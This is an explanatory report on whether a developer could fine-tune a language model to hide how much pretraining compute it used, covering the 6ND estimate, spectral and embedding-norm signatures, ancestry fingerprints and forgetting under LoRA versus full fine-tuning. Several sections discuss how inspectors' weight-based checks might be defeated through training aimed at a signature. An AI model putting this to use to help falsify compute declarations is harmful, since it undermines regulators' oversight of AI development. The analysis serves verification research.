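# The capability and compute cost of fine-tuning a model to hide how much pretraining it had

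## Pretraining compute and how finished weights might reveal it

A large language model's weights, or parameters, are the many numbers that determine how it predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. Developers set most of the weights in one long run called pretraining. They start from random values, feed in trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The model's pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations this run uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

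Regulators want to know a model's pretraining compute because it roughly tracks what the model can do, and because a developer can work it out before anyone has used the model. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Declared compute is the figure that a developer or state reports to a regulator or treaty partner, and it can be false. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) name two main worries for enforcement, that providers will under-report compute or never declare a model at all.

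Pretraining leaves traces in the weights, however, and some of them might contradict a false declaration of pretraining compute. A developer who feared this could train the model further to hide them. Whether that would be worth doing depends on how much compute the extra training uses, how much capability the model loses, and what the developer gains from the false figure.

### Counting the operations

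Take one token passing through a dense transformer, the standard architecture, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. Nearly all the work is matrix multiplication, and there each weight accounts for one multiplication and one addition. Computing the prediction, the forward pass, therefore costs about 2N operations for a model with N parameters. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights, costs about twice as much, because it does two things at every layer: it carries the error signal back to the layer before (2N over the whole model) and it computes the correction for each weight (another 2N). That makes 6N per token, and over D training tokens

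C ≈ 6 × N × D.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this estimate, which has become the convention. It omits the token embeddings and the part of the attention compute that grows with context length, the amount of text the model reads at once. For a transformer of standard proportions, the omitted attention compute, as a fraction of what the formula counts, is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width. At the width of the largest GPT-3 (12,288), this is under 1% for a context of 1,024 tokens and about two thirds for a context of 100,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues therefore advise a finer formula for training on very long sequences.

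The formula is approximate even in ordinary cases. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while the developers counted 5.76 × 10²³. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, N must count only the active parameters. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, uses the formula to compare about a dozen systems and notes that it gives "an estimate, not a measured total", and that the training stages included differ from model to model. Reinforcement learning needs a separate estimate because the model uses forward passes to generate its own practice text, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) separates it from the pretraining run for this reason. Pretraining compute here means the main run alone.

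### Tokens per parameter

Because compute depends on the product of N and D, a developer can use the same amount to train a large model briefly or a small one for a long time. The ratio D/N, tokens per parameter, measures this tradeoff. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find the best split for a given amount of compute, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the tokens, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. Chinchilla's ratio, 20 tokens per parameter, became the rule of thumb for compute-optimal training.

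Later developers deliberately trained far past the Chinchilla ratio. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this wastes some training compute, but the resulting model is small for its ability and so takes little compute to run. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites two of Meta's models, Llama-2-7B, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, and Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) puts modern practice at ten times the Chinchilla ratio or more.

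All the arithmetic from here on uses one hypothetical case. A developer pretrains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens but declares 10 trillion.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6 × N × D (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
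| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 1.8 trillion | about 260 | 7.6 × 10²² |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Example, true | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 200 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Example, declared | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 100 | 6 × 10²⁴ |

Anyone holding the weights can count the parameters, N, so a developer who understates pretraining compute has to lie about the number of training tokens, D. Suppose a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens but declares only 10 trillion. Neither the true 200 tokens per parameter nor the declared 100 would be unusual by current standards. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled a network's prediction error as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E is the error that no model could remove and the other terms shrink with size and with training length. At fixed N, the hidden 10 trillion tokens reduce only the last term,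 and by less than the first 10 trillion did.

### Changing the weights afterwards

Almost all developers fine-tune a pretrained model before releasing it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data so that it follows instructions or writes good code. An inspector would therefore expect signs of fine-tuning in any finished model, and could not treat them as evidence of bad faith.

In full fine-tuning every weight may change. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts the change severely. As Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, define it, the developer freezes each chosen weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, and learns an addition to it that is the product of two thin matrices:

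W + BA, where B is d × r and A is r × k.

The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the addition can act, and is far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. For a square matrix 12,288 wide, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts fewer than 200,000. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough to adapt GPT-3 to some tasks. After training, the developer can add BA to W and store only the sum, leaving no separate adapter in the finished file for an inspector to notice.

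The two methods matter here because they allow very different amounts of movement in the weights, and perhaps very different amounts of damage.

### What the weights might give away

A signature here is any quantity that can be measured on finished weights and varies with pretraining compute, so it could provide evidence against a declaration of that compute. Displacement is how much a signature's value changes when someone modifies the weights. Large changes to the weights can leave a signature's value almost unchanged.

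Three kinds of signature in the finished weights might plausibly reveal pretraining compute. A weight matrix's norm measures its overall size, and its spectrum is the list of its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs along its principal directions. Embedding-row norms measure the length of the row of weights that represents each token, which tends to grow as the token appears in training. Rounding damage is the accuracy lost when the weights are stored in fewer bits, and it may be worse in models that trained for longer.

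The best evidence on norms and spectra comes from *Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026). They pretrained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens and compared them with a public checkpoint of the same design trained on 4 trillion. The norms rose to a peak at around 100 billion tokens and then fell, so the same norm can fit two quite different training lengths. The shapes of the spectra are more suggestive. A random matrix has a spectrum with a known smooth form. After 20 billion tokens the attention matrices had grown a heavy tail, and from 100 billion onwards they showed outliers and several narrow peaks. An expert could put these stages in order, but neighbouring runs differ in length by a factor of four to ten, and the example requires distinguishing lengths that differ by a factor of two. Borodin and colleagues also varied the length of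 pretraining only at this one model size, so their data can't show whether the norms peak at a fixed number of tokens or at roughly 100 tokens per parameter. If the latter, the example's declared length would be near the peak, where norms change least.

Embedding rows give a cleaner signal, but of each token's share of the training text rather than the total amount of training. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined four open models in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* Vocabularies usually include a few tokens that no text can produce, and their rows give a baseline for zero exposure. Ordinary tokens whose frequency in public text is known give a calibration curve relating a row's norm to its token's frequency. In all four models, the single-byte rows that still had their starting norms were exactly the thirteen for byte values that cannot occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding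 of text, so the weights do record exposure. But norm rises with frequency only up to a point that differs between models, and for the larger of the two Qwen models, frequencies estimated from the norms matched the corpus estimates only to within a factor of four. More fundamentally, turning shares into counts requires the total number of training tokens, which is what an inspector would be trying to find out. Zhang and colleagues borrow the 36 trillion disclosed for an earlier Qwen generation.

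The evidence that rounding damage reveals the amount of pretraining is indirect. Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, mostly of 30 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. Across that range, the noise always worsened predictions more in models that had trained longer. Rounding also shifts every weight slightly, so it would probably have a similar effect, but their experiments used noise and fine-tuning, and rounding errors are not random draws. The noise effect is attractive to an inspector because it moves in only one direction as pretraining increases, unlike the norms.

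An inspector can learn little from any of these measurements, such as the spectrum of the weights or the loss from rounding them, without comparison models of known training length and similar design, data and learning-rate schedule, all of which the developer under inspection chose.

### The inspector's position

No known published method both estimates total pretraining compute from weights alone and has been tested against a developer trying to defeat it. The method of Zhang and colleagues comes closest, but it estimates something narrower and was tested on models whose makers had no reason to interfere.

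Proposals for verifying compute rely on evidence other than finished weights. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, uses weight snapshots that a chip's firmware logs during training, which an inspector checks against the developer's stored transcript of the run. Shavit assumes an opponent that gains from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant, which is a useful model for the present question. The *Summary* of ways to verify international agreements from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours a halt to advanced AI development, relies on tracking chips, auditing their logs and re-running a sample of the work on trusted hardware.

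Erben and colleagues propose that regulators compare the 6 × N × D figure with a second estimate from hardware: number of chips × peak speed × hours × the fraction of peak speed achieved. A gap of more than tenfold would be evidence of non-compliance. However, honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and the fraction of peak speed ordinarily lies between 20 and 60 per cent. The developer in the example understates its compute by a factor of two, so it would pass. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a provider's own figures would not expose fraudulent reporting. Their other check, records from cloud companies, is less useful when the developer owns the data centre. A signature in the weights would be useful in these cases, provided that it could distinguish 10 trillion training tokens from 20 trillion and that the developer could not change it with little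 compute.

### The argument that disguise defeats itself

There is a seemingly plausible argument that the developer could not hide the compute. The developer would have to change the weights until their signature fit the declaration. Pretraining set the weights to values that make the model capable, so changing them would reduce its ability. That loss, together with the compute used for the disguising run, may exceed whatever the developer gains from the false declaration.

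The steps in this argument are not equally strong. The first assumes a signature sharp enough to contradict the developer's declaration. If no such signature exists, the developer has nothing to hide and loses nothing. The second, that shifting the signature requires changing the weights, is true by definition because the signature is computed from the weights, but it leaves open how much they must change for a given shift. The argument depends most on the third step, that changing the weights reduces the model's abilities, which relies on forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities that further training often causes. People routinely fine-tune models and remain happy using them, so this claim cannot hold for every change. The question is whether it holds for changes large enough to shift a signature by the required amount.

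The natural benchmark for the final comparison is the model the developer in the example would have had by stopping at 10 trillion tokens and declaring them truthfully. If the disguise removes more ability than the second 10 trillion tokens added, the developer ends up with a worse model than the honest one, despite using twice the pretraining and extra compute for the disguise.

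## How far fine-tuning moves the statistics an inspector would read

Fine-tuning can change a model's weights a lot while leaving their norms and spectra almost unchanged, and ordinary further training has this effect in the best-studied family of open models. An inspector can therefore examine a fine-tuned model and see spectra close to those it had at the end of pretraining. A developer who wanted to hide how much pretraining a model had could not rely on ordinary fine-tuning to change these statistics.

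### A large change that leaves the spectrum alone

Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors any matrix W as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, and the columns of U are perpendicular output directions. W maps each input direction to the matching output direction and stretches it by the corresponding singular value in Σ. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) stretches the horizontal direction by 3 and leaves the vertical direction unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1.

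Rotating every output of this matrix by about 37 degrees gives a new matrix with rows (2.4, −0.6) and (1.8, 0.8). It sends the horizontal input (1, 0) to (2.4, 1.8), which still has length 3, and the vertical input (0, 1) to (−0.6, 0.8), which still has length 1. The singular values are still 3 and 1, although all four entries have changed. The usual measure of a matrix's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm is 3.16 for the original matrix and 2.0 for the difference between the two matrices, so the rotation changes the weights by 63% of their original size without moving the spectrum.

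Several other summaries that an inspector might compute depend only on the singular values, so the rotation doesn't change them either. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 3. Effective rank estimates how many directions matter. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values' shares of their sum (here ¾ and ¼), which gives about 1.75 out of a possible 2.

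The size of the weight change does limit how far the spectrum can move. By Mirsky's inequality, a standard result in matrix theory, the distance between the old and new lists of singular values is at most the Frobenius norm of the change in the weights. Replacing the 3 in the first matrix with 3.5, for example, changes both the weights and the spectrum by 0.5. A developer who needs to shift a spectrum by a given amount must therefore change the weights by at least that much. This supports the second step of the self-defeating argument, but the inequality does not show how much a weight change of that size would reduce the model's ability.

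### Continued pretraining in the OLMo 2 models

Borodin and colleagues looked for this pattern in OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They used the one-billion-parameter (1B) models already described, plus released checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, and 13 billion parameters, pretrained on 5 trillion. They then continued pretraining these models on billions more tokens of raw text, usually from one domain. The text was mathematics, instructions, source code, web text like the original pretraining data, or a mixture. Most runs used 20 billion tokens, which is 0.5% of 4 trillion, but some 1B runs used 10 or 50 billion, and the 13B model used 10 billion.

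Continued pretraining hardly changed the singular values. To check that the small differences did not matter, Borodin and colleagues took models that had continued on mathematics, decomposed each attention and feed-forward matrix, and replaced the new singular values with those from before the continued pretraining, keeping the new singular vectors. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, stayed the same. So the models had learned their mathematics by rotating the singular vectors, and the changes in the singular values had no effect that the test could detect.

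They measured rotation by agreement, the absolute cosine of the angle between output directions before and after fine-tuning. An agreement of 1 means no rotation, and in the small example above it would be 0.8. Fine-tuning on web text rotated the vectors least, as expected for data close to what the model had already seen, and fine-tuning on mathematics and instructions rotated them more. In models pretrained on at least 100 billion tokens, the vectors that rotated most were near the narrow peaks in the attention spectra.

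Rotation also became less even across attention heads as pretraining lengthened. Attention heads are the parallel units a transformer layer uses to draw information from earlier tokens. In the model pretrained on 20 billion tokens, continued pretraining changed the heads by roughly similar amounts. In the model pretrained on 4 trillion, a few heads changed a great deal whatever the domain, others changed only for particular domains, and many hardly changed.

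Much of this movement was unnecessary. Borodin and colleagues restored heads one at a time to their state before continued pretraining, starting with those that had changed least on the new domain relative to how much they changed on ordinary web text. They could undo the updates to as many as 60% of heads without a measurable loss of quality, and restoring about 15% of the heads in the 7B model raised its mathematics score by up to 4%. In the 1B model with only 20 billion tokens of pretraining, however, restoring heads quickly degraded performance. They also decomposed the updates and removed the weakest directions. The 7B model kept its accuracy on GSM8K with half of the directions removed, and the 13B model with 70% removed. The 1B models lost about a tenth of their accuracy with 30% removed.

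Borodin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged the weights of two models that had started from the same checkpoint and continued training on different domains. After 20 billion tokens of pretraining, the averaged models did worse at mathematics than a straight line between the parents' scores would predict. After 400 billion they roughly matched the line, and after 4 trillion they beat it, clearly in the 7B model. Longer pretraining therefore left more room to move the weights between these particular points without losing performance. This seems to conflict with Springer and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining makes models easier to damage with random noise, but the two are compatible if damage depends on the direction of a weight change as well as its distance.

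Because the spectra stayed stable during continued pretraining, which is also training on text, an inspector cannot use them to count tokens. Smaller weight updates may partly explain this stability. In the runs that Borodin and colleagues pretrained themselves, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, peaked at 4 × 10⁻⁴ and declined to a tenth of that. Continued pretraining began at the reduced rate and declined to zero, so its updates were on average about a tenth as large. If the spectra also stayed stable in the shortest-trained model, where 20 billion extra tokens doubled the total, then the attention spectrum depends heavily on how training proceeded and only loosely on the number of tokens.

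The training recipe's weight decay may also help explain why the norms fall after peaking at around 100 billion tokens. It shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and a norm depends on the balance between that shrinkage and the growth from learning.

The spectra of the feed-forward matrices did change steadily in the study. They stay close to a power law, in which the number of singular values falls off smoothly with their size, but the fit got worse as pretraining lengthened. However, the comparison was between 20 billion and 400 billion tokens, a twentyfold difference, whereas the running example has a twofold one. Borodin and colleagues acknowledge that all of these results come from one family of models and one optimiser, AdamW.

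### How precisely embedding rows record exposure

The embedding study by Zhang and colleagues shows how precise another signature could be for an inspector. They estimated how often each token occurs by running each model's own tokenizer over 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages and weighting the results by a guess at the mixture of sources in pretraining. In Qwen3.8-27B, the baseline for zero exposure is 243 spare rows added as padding. Nearly all of them have norms below 0.233, and their median is 0.228, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens.

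The typical norm in this model rises from 0.78 for tokens that occur about six times in a billion to 1.11 for tokens that occur about once in 5,600, then drops to 1.05 for the most frequent tokens. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to a known effect in which training shortens the vectors of very common tokens by pulling them towards the average direction. Because of the drop, the same norm can correspond to two quite different frequencies, and the point where the norm starts to fall differs even between two Qwen models with the same vocabulary.

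The fold decides whether the method works. Zhang and colleagues took the rows for single bytes above the ASCII range, which models use mainly to spell out rare characters, and read a frequency for each from the norms of ordinary tokens. They then compared the median with the median from public text:

| Model | Norm peaks at a frequency near | Frequency read from norms | Frequency in public text | Error |
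|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | no peak visible | 10⁻⁴·⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁴·³⁹ | about 10% too low |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10⁻³·⁷⁵ | 10⁻⁵·³⁰ | 10⁻⁴·⁶⁹ | 4 times too low |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10⁻⁵·²⁵ | 10⁻⁶·⁴¹ | 10⁻⁴·⁶⁹ | about 50 times too low |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 10⁻⁴·⁷⁵ | 10⁻⁵·⁸¹ | 10⁻⁴·⁰³ | about 60 times too low |

In the two models with large errors, the bytes lie beyond the fold. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as accurate to within an order of magnitude for an individual model.

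In Qwen3.8-27B, token norm rises by 0.33 as token frequency rises by a factor of about 30,000. If halving the length of training affected a token's norm in the same way as halving its frequency, the norm would fall by roughly 0.02, or 2%. To detect this drop, an inspector would have to know the particular model's calibration curve to within a fraction of that 2%, but the peak norms of the two Qwen models differ by 0.15.

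Zhang and colleagues give no figure for how far fine-tuning moves the statistics an inspector would read. They worked from finished models, so they could not separate the effect of pretraining on a norm from that of later fine-tuning.

Embedding rows that no text reaches might measure training length better than heavily used rows. Under weight decay, a row that receives no other updates shrinks by an amount that depends on the sum of the learning rates over the run. In MiniCPM5-2B, the rows for the thirteen impossible byte values have norms between 0.03 and 0.33, against more than 0.78 for trained rows, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that weight decay is the cause. To convert the shrinkage into tokens, an inspector would need the starting norm, the decay rate, the learning-rate schedule and the batch size. Some recipes, including the one Borodin and colleagues used, exempt embeddings from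 decay. The bigger weakness is that the model doesn't use these rows, so their values are poor evidence against a developer with a motive to change them. The 478 reserved rows in MiniCPM5-2B are exactly zero, which no ordinary training run would produce.

### Ancestry fingerprints

Several groups have tried to determine from weights whether one model descends from another, usually to catch a company passing off someone else's model as its own. A useful ancestry fingerprint should stay the same however long training continues, so it would not work as a compute signature, which has to change with the amount of training.

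Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, compute the standard deviation of the entries in each attention matrix, layer by layer. Because weights average close to zero, this is very nearly the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of entries, so the fingerprint uses the same norms as before. They then rescale the sequence of values to mean zero and variance one and correlate it with another model's. The rescaling discards the overall level of the norms, which might have tracked compute, and keeps the pattern across layers.

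They applied this to Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that Huawei presented as its own work, and found an average correlation of 0.927 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They concluded that Huawei had converted Qwen's weights and trained them further. They list no affiliation except an "Honest AGI" community. In July 2025, Huawei denied that it had built the model by further training another company's model.

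The correlation is striking, but Yoon and colleagues had little basis for judging how often unrelated models would produce one as high. Correlations between pairs within the Qwen family range from 0.4 to 0.9. The feed-forward matrices of the two disputed models also match closely, which strengthens the case, and known fine-tunes of Llama and Qwen models keep their parents' patterns. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested the method on small 12-layer models with known histories. It wrongly gave a high correlation (0.950) for two models with different random starting weights, and a low one (0.489) for a model and its own descendant after further training on source code. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and Yoon and colleagues had already warned that their own method might fail below a billion parameters, so the test weakens confidence in the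 Pangu finding without refuting it.

Huawei's documentation claims that Pangu was trained on 13 trillion tokens, and Yoon and colleagues take the match as proof that even this much further training doesn't erase the pattern. That would be remarkable, but it assumes that Pangu was derived from another model, which Huawei denies. If Huawei trained Pangu from scratch, there was no inherited pattern to erase, and the match is not evidence that the pattern survives training.

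Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, calibrate their fingerprint against models known to be independently trained, which makes it better supported. In each feed-forward block, they multiply the output matrix by the input matrix and subtract the part proportional to the identity matrix, because independently trained models share that part. The remainder is specific to one training run, and they compare it between two models by cosine similarity, averaged over the blocks. The chat version that Meta made from Llama-2-7B scores 0.995 against the base model, while seven independently trained models with the same architecture all score below 0.001. Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2 by long continued pretraining on source code, scores 0.336.

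Among public models, the chat model kept this quantity nearly intact after ordinary fine-tuning, while Code Llama lost two thirds of it after extensive continued pretraining. This fits what Borodin and colleagues found, because the remainder of the product depends on singular vectors as well as singular values, and continued pretraining rotates the vectors.

Thakur and Khoury also give an extreme example of weights changing while a signature does not. The order of the hidden units in a feed-forward layer is arbitrary, so shuffling them consistently leaves the model's outputs unchanged. When Thakur and Khoury did this to fine-tuned versions of four public models, the plain cosine similarity between each version's weights and its parent's, which can be at most 1, fell by more than 0.93, while their own score did not change. The shuffle also leaves the singular values of the matrices unchanged,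 because reordering rows or columns is a kind of rotation or reflection.

Li and colleagues propose a fingerprint that comes from a model's initial weights. They found that a transformer with random weights already favours certain outputs when fed random input, and that the random seed determines which. A weak trace of this preference survives training. They trained models from four different seeds and could match each one to its own starting weights at the 1% significance level. Models trained on the same data in the same order but from a different seed did not match.

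These fingerprints could help an inspector if they show that a declared model descends from a public model of known training length, because the parent's pretraining compute is then a lower bound on the true figure. The developer in the running example pretrained from scratch, so there is no public parent to find. The score that Thakur and Khoury use falls as training continues, so in principle an inspector with an early checkpoint of the same run could use it to estimate roughly how much training followed. But that inspector would already have better evidence than the finished weights.

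### Training aimed at the signature

The statistics described so far stayed stable under training that was not meant to change them. Continued pretraining rewards a model for predicting mathematical text, not for changing its spectrum. The OLMo 2 results therefore show that a model can learn mathematics while its spectrum stays stable, but not that changing the spectrum would make the model worse at mathematics. A developer trying to shift a signature would train explicitly for that.

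In an experiment designed for another purpose, Borodin and colleagues kept a model's singular vectors fixed and randomly shuffled its singular values among them. Performance fell almost to zero, even though the list of singular values was unchanged. Shuffling only the bulk, the large group of values that resembles the spectrum of a random matrix, caused no significant loss. The pairing of singular values with vectors therefore matters a great deal for the largest values and rather little for the rest. This is only weak evidence that the bulk could tolerate some alteration, because its values are similar to one another and swapping them disturbs the model only mildly. The outliers that distinguish longer pretraining lie outside the bulk.

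Thakur and Khoury measured how much performance descendant models lose when they are trained specifically to lower their ancestry score. In small feed-forward networks, bringing the score down to the threshold for unrelated models reduced performance by 1.5%, and pushing it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. They caution that the result may not carry over to other architectures, other measures of performance or better-resourced attempts.

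*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) gives further evidence that stability under ordinary fine-tuning can mislead. It reports a weight-audit signal that held under ordinary fine-tuning but failed in one 1.5-billion-parameter model under training aimed at the signal.

Understating pretraining compute could take either less or more capability loss and fine-tuning compute than these cases did. It might take less because the required change in the statistic is smaller. The ancestry score has to fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0, whereas the developer in the example only needs to move a signature from its value at 20 trillion tokens to its value at 10 trillion. Those values may be so close that no inspector could tell them apart, in which case the developer would not need to fine-tune at all.

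Hiding how much pretraining a model had might be harder than hiding which model it was fine-tuned from, because the developer has to match a particular value. A developer hiding a model's parent can move the model anywhere far from it, but one claiming 10 trillion tokens of pretraining has to make every statistic the inspector computes fit that claim. The norms, spectra and embedding rows don't necessarily change together during training, and the inspector can choose some of the statistics after the developer has handed over the weights. Ordinary training helps little, because more text adds to the model's exposure and the developer needs the model to look as if it had less.

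A feasible experiment would settle how much ability a model loses when fine-tuning changes its spectra to hide pretraining. A researcher would pretrain two models of the same design, one for twice as long as the other, and check whether any spectral signature separates them. If one does, the researcher would train the longer-trained model further until that signature matches the other model's, then measure the loss in ability. With 1-billion-parameter models and 200 and 400 billion tokens, the two pretraining runs would take about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6 × N × D estimate, or 0.03% of the pretraining compute in the running example.

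## How much a model forgets under LoRA and under full fine-tuning

The argument that disguising a model's pretraining defeats itself depends on further training making the model forget earlier abilities. Researchers have measured forgetting many times, mostly to help developers teach a model something new, and much of that work compares full fine-tuning with LoRA. LoRA usually causes less forgetting, but this tends to happen when it changes the model little. The experiments therefore give a developer little reason to expect that LoRA can disguise a model without damaging its abilities.

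### Two measures of forgetting

The most common measure of forgetting is how much fine-tuning lowers the model's accuracy on benchmark questions unrelated to the new training. This is close to what a developer cares about, but it is coarse. Fine-tuning can teach the model some answers while making it get others wrong, and the score shows only the net change.

The other measure is loss on text like the pretraining data. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one quarter gives 1.39. Averaging the loss over a large sample reveals small changes that a benchmark would miss. Loss is harder to interpret than a benchmark score, because few people could say how much worse a model is to use when its loss rises by 0.05.

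*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) uses a variant of this loss that replaces the true next token with the base model's own prediction, so it measures how far the model has moved from its earlier behaviour. In the paper, fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 6,400 examples of instructions and answers lowered its accuracy on a hard set of school science questions only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2% of the questions. Accuracy is the more relevant measure of how much capability a model loses when it is fine-tuned to hide its pretraining, since a model that makes different mistakes at the same rate is about as useful as before. Loss gives earlier warning that abilities outside the benchmark may have suffered.

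### The 2024 comparison on Llama-2-7B

Most later work on this subject responds to *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, using four datasets. Two are raw text for continued pretraining, one of Python code and one of mathematical web pages, each up to 20 billion tokens, or about 1% of the model's pretraining data. The other two are instruction data, with 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers and 103 million tokens of mathematics problems and answers.

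The benchmarks for learning were GSM8K for mathematics and HumanEval for code. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and the score is the share of the model's programs that pass every test. The measure of retained ability was the average accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday event; WinoGrande, where it picks what a pronoun refers to; and ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions.

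Each cell in the table gives the score on the new skill, then the retained score. The instruction runs made four passes, or epochs, through the data.

| Training data | Base model (approximate) | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | 0.14 / 0.64 | 0.162 / 0.635 | 0.196 / 0.626 | 0.224 / 0.617 | 0.263 / 0.545 |
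| Mathematical text, 20 billion tokens | 0.14 / 0.64 | 0.158 / 0.637 | 0.163 / 0.627 | 0.202 / 0.616 | 0.293 / 0.618 |
| Code instructions, 4 epochs | 0.14 / 0.64 | 0.358 / 0.652 | 0.417 / 0.632 | 0.498 / 0.631 | 0.470 / 0.512 |
| Mathematics instructions, 4 epochs | 0.14 / 0.64 | 0.580 / 0.616 | 0.624 / 0.608 | 0.625 / 0.599 | 0.642 / 0.590 |

The base column is approximate because Biderman and colleagues' tables have no row for the base model. They give its GSM8K score in the text as 0.145. The other values come from their mildest runs, LoRA at rank 16 after 0.25 billion tokens, which should have barely changed the model. Since a few instruction runs retained slightly more than 0.64, differences of a point or two are probably noise.

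On Python code, full fine-tuning learned the most and forgot by far the most. Random guessing would average about 0.33 across the three retention benchmarks, because two offer mostly four options and WinoGrande offers two. Full fine-tuning removed roughly a third of the base model's advantage over guessing, and LoRA at rank 256 removed about a tenth.

The gap in retention disappeared on mathematical text, where the two methods scored 0.618 and 0.616 after 20 billion tokens. Full fine-tuning's lowest score was 0.613, at 16 billion tokens, but it learned far more than LoRA. Biderman and colleagues point out that the mathematical pages consist largely of English sentences, which are closer to what the retention benchmarks test.

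The kind of training data can affect forgetting more than the number of tokens does. Sixteen passes of full fine-tuning on the code instructions, about 1.2 billion tokens, cut the retained score to 0.414, while 20 billion tokens of raw code left it at 0.545. A broad mixture of conversations, mathematics and code had the opposite effect at first. After two passes, full fine-tuning had raised the GSM8K score from 0.145 to 0.324, and the retained score was 0.660, the highest for any method at that point. With longer training the model began to lose ability, and its retained score fell to 0.621 after six passes.

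### Comparing runs that learned the same amount

A method that learns less would be expected to forget less, so the fairer comparison is between runs that reached similar scores on the new skill. Biderman and colleagues plotted learning against forgetting for this purpose, and their tables allow the same comparison for rank 256:

| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
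| Python code | 0.224 / 0.617 after 20 billion tokens | 0.218 / 0.599 after 4 billion |
| Mathematical text | 0.203 / 0.620 after 16 billion tokens | 0.224 / 0.629 after 4 billion |
| Code instructions | 0.498 / 0.631 after 4 epochs | 0.497 / 0.446 after 8 epochs |
| Mathematics instructions | 0.625 / 0.599 after 4 epochs | 0.641 / 0.599 after 2 epochs |

For Python code, LoRA's advantage in retained score shrinks from 0.072 to 0.018 at equal learning, so about three quarters of it came from LoRA learning less. For both kinds of mathematics, full fine-tuning learned slightly more and retained at least as much. LoRA kept a large advantage at equal learning only on code instructions, where full fine-tuning did the most damage. Biderman and colleagues tried to restrain full fine-tuning there with two standard methods, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during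 training), but neither reduced the forgetting.

They concluded that LoRA could offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning the better one for mathematics. They described rank as a way to choose a point on the trade-off.

### What each method did to the weights

Biderman and colleagues also computed singular value decompositions of the weight matrices of the models trained on Python code, which connects forgetting to the signatures an inspector might look for. In the 4,096-wide attention matrix they show, the spectrum after full fine-tuning was very similar to the original. Both before and after, the matrix needed around 2,000 singular directions to account for 90% of its variance (the sum of its squared singular values).

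The update, which is the difference between the two matrices, also needed more than 1,500 directions, so it was far from low-rank. Across the model, updates already had ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical LoRA adapters after only 0.25 billion tokens. Ranks rose with further training and were higher in feed-forward matrices than in attention matrices. Biderman and colleagues caution that this shows what full fine-tuning usually finds and doesn't rule out a low-rank solution that would work equally well.

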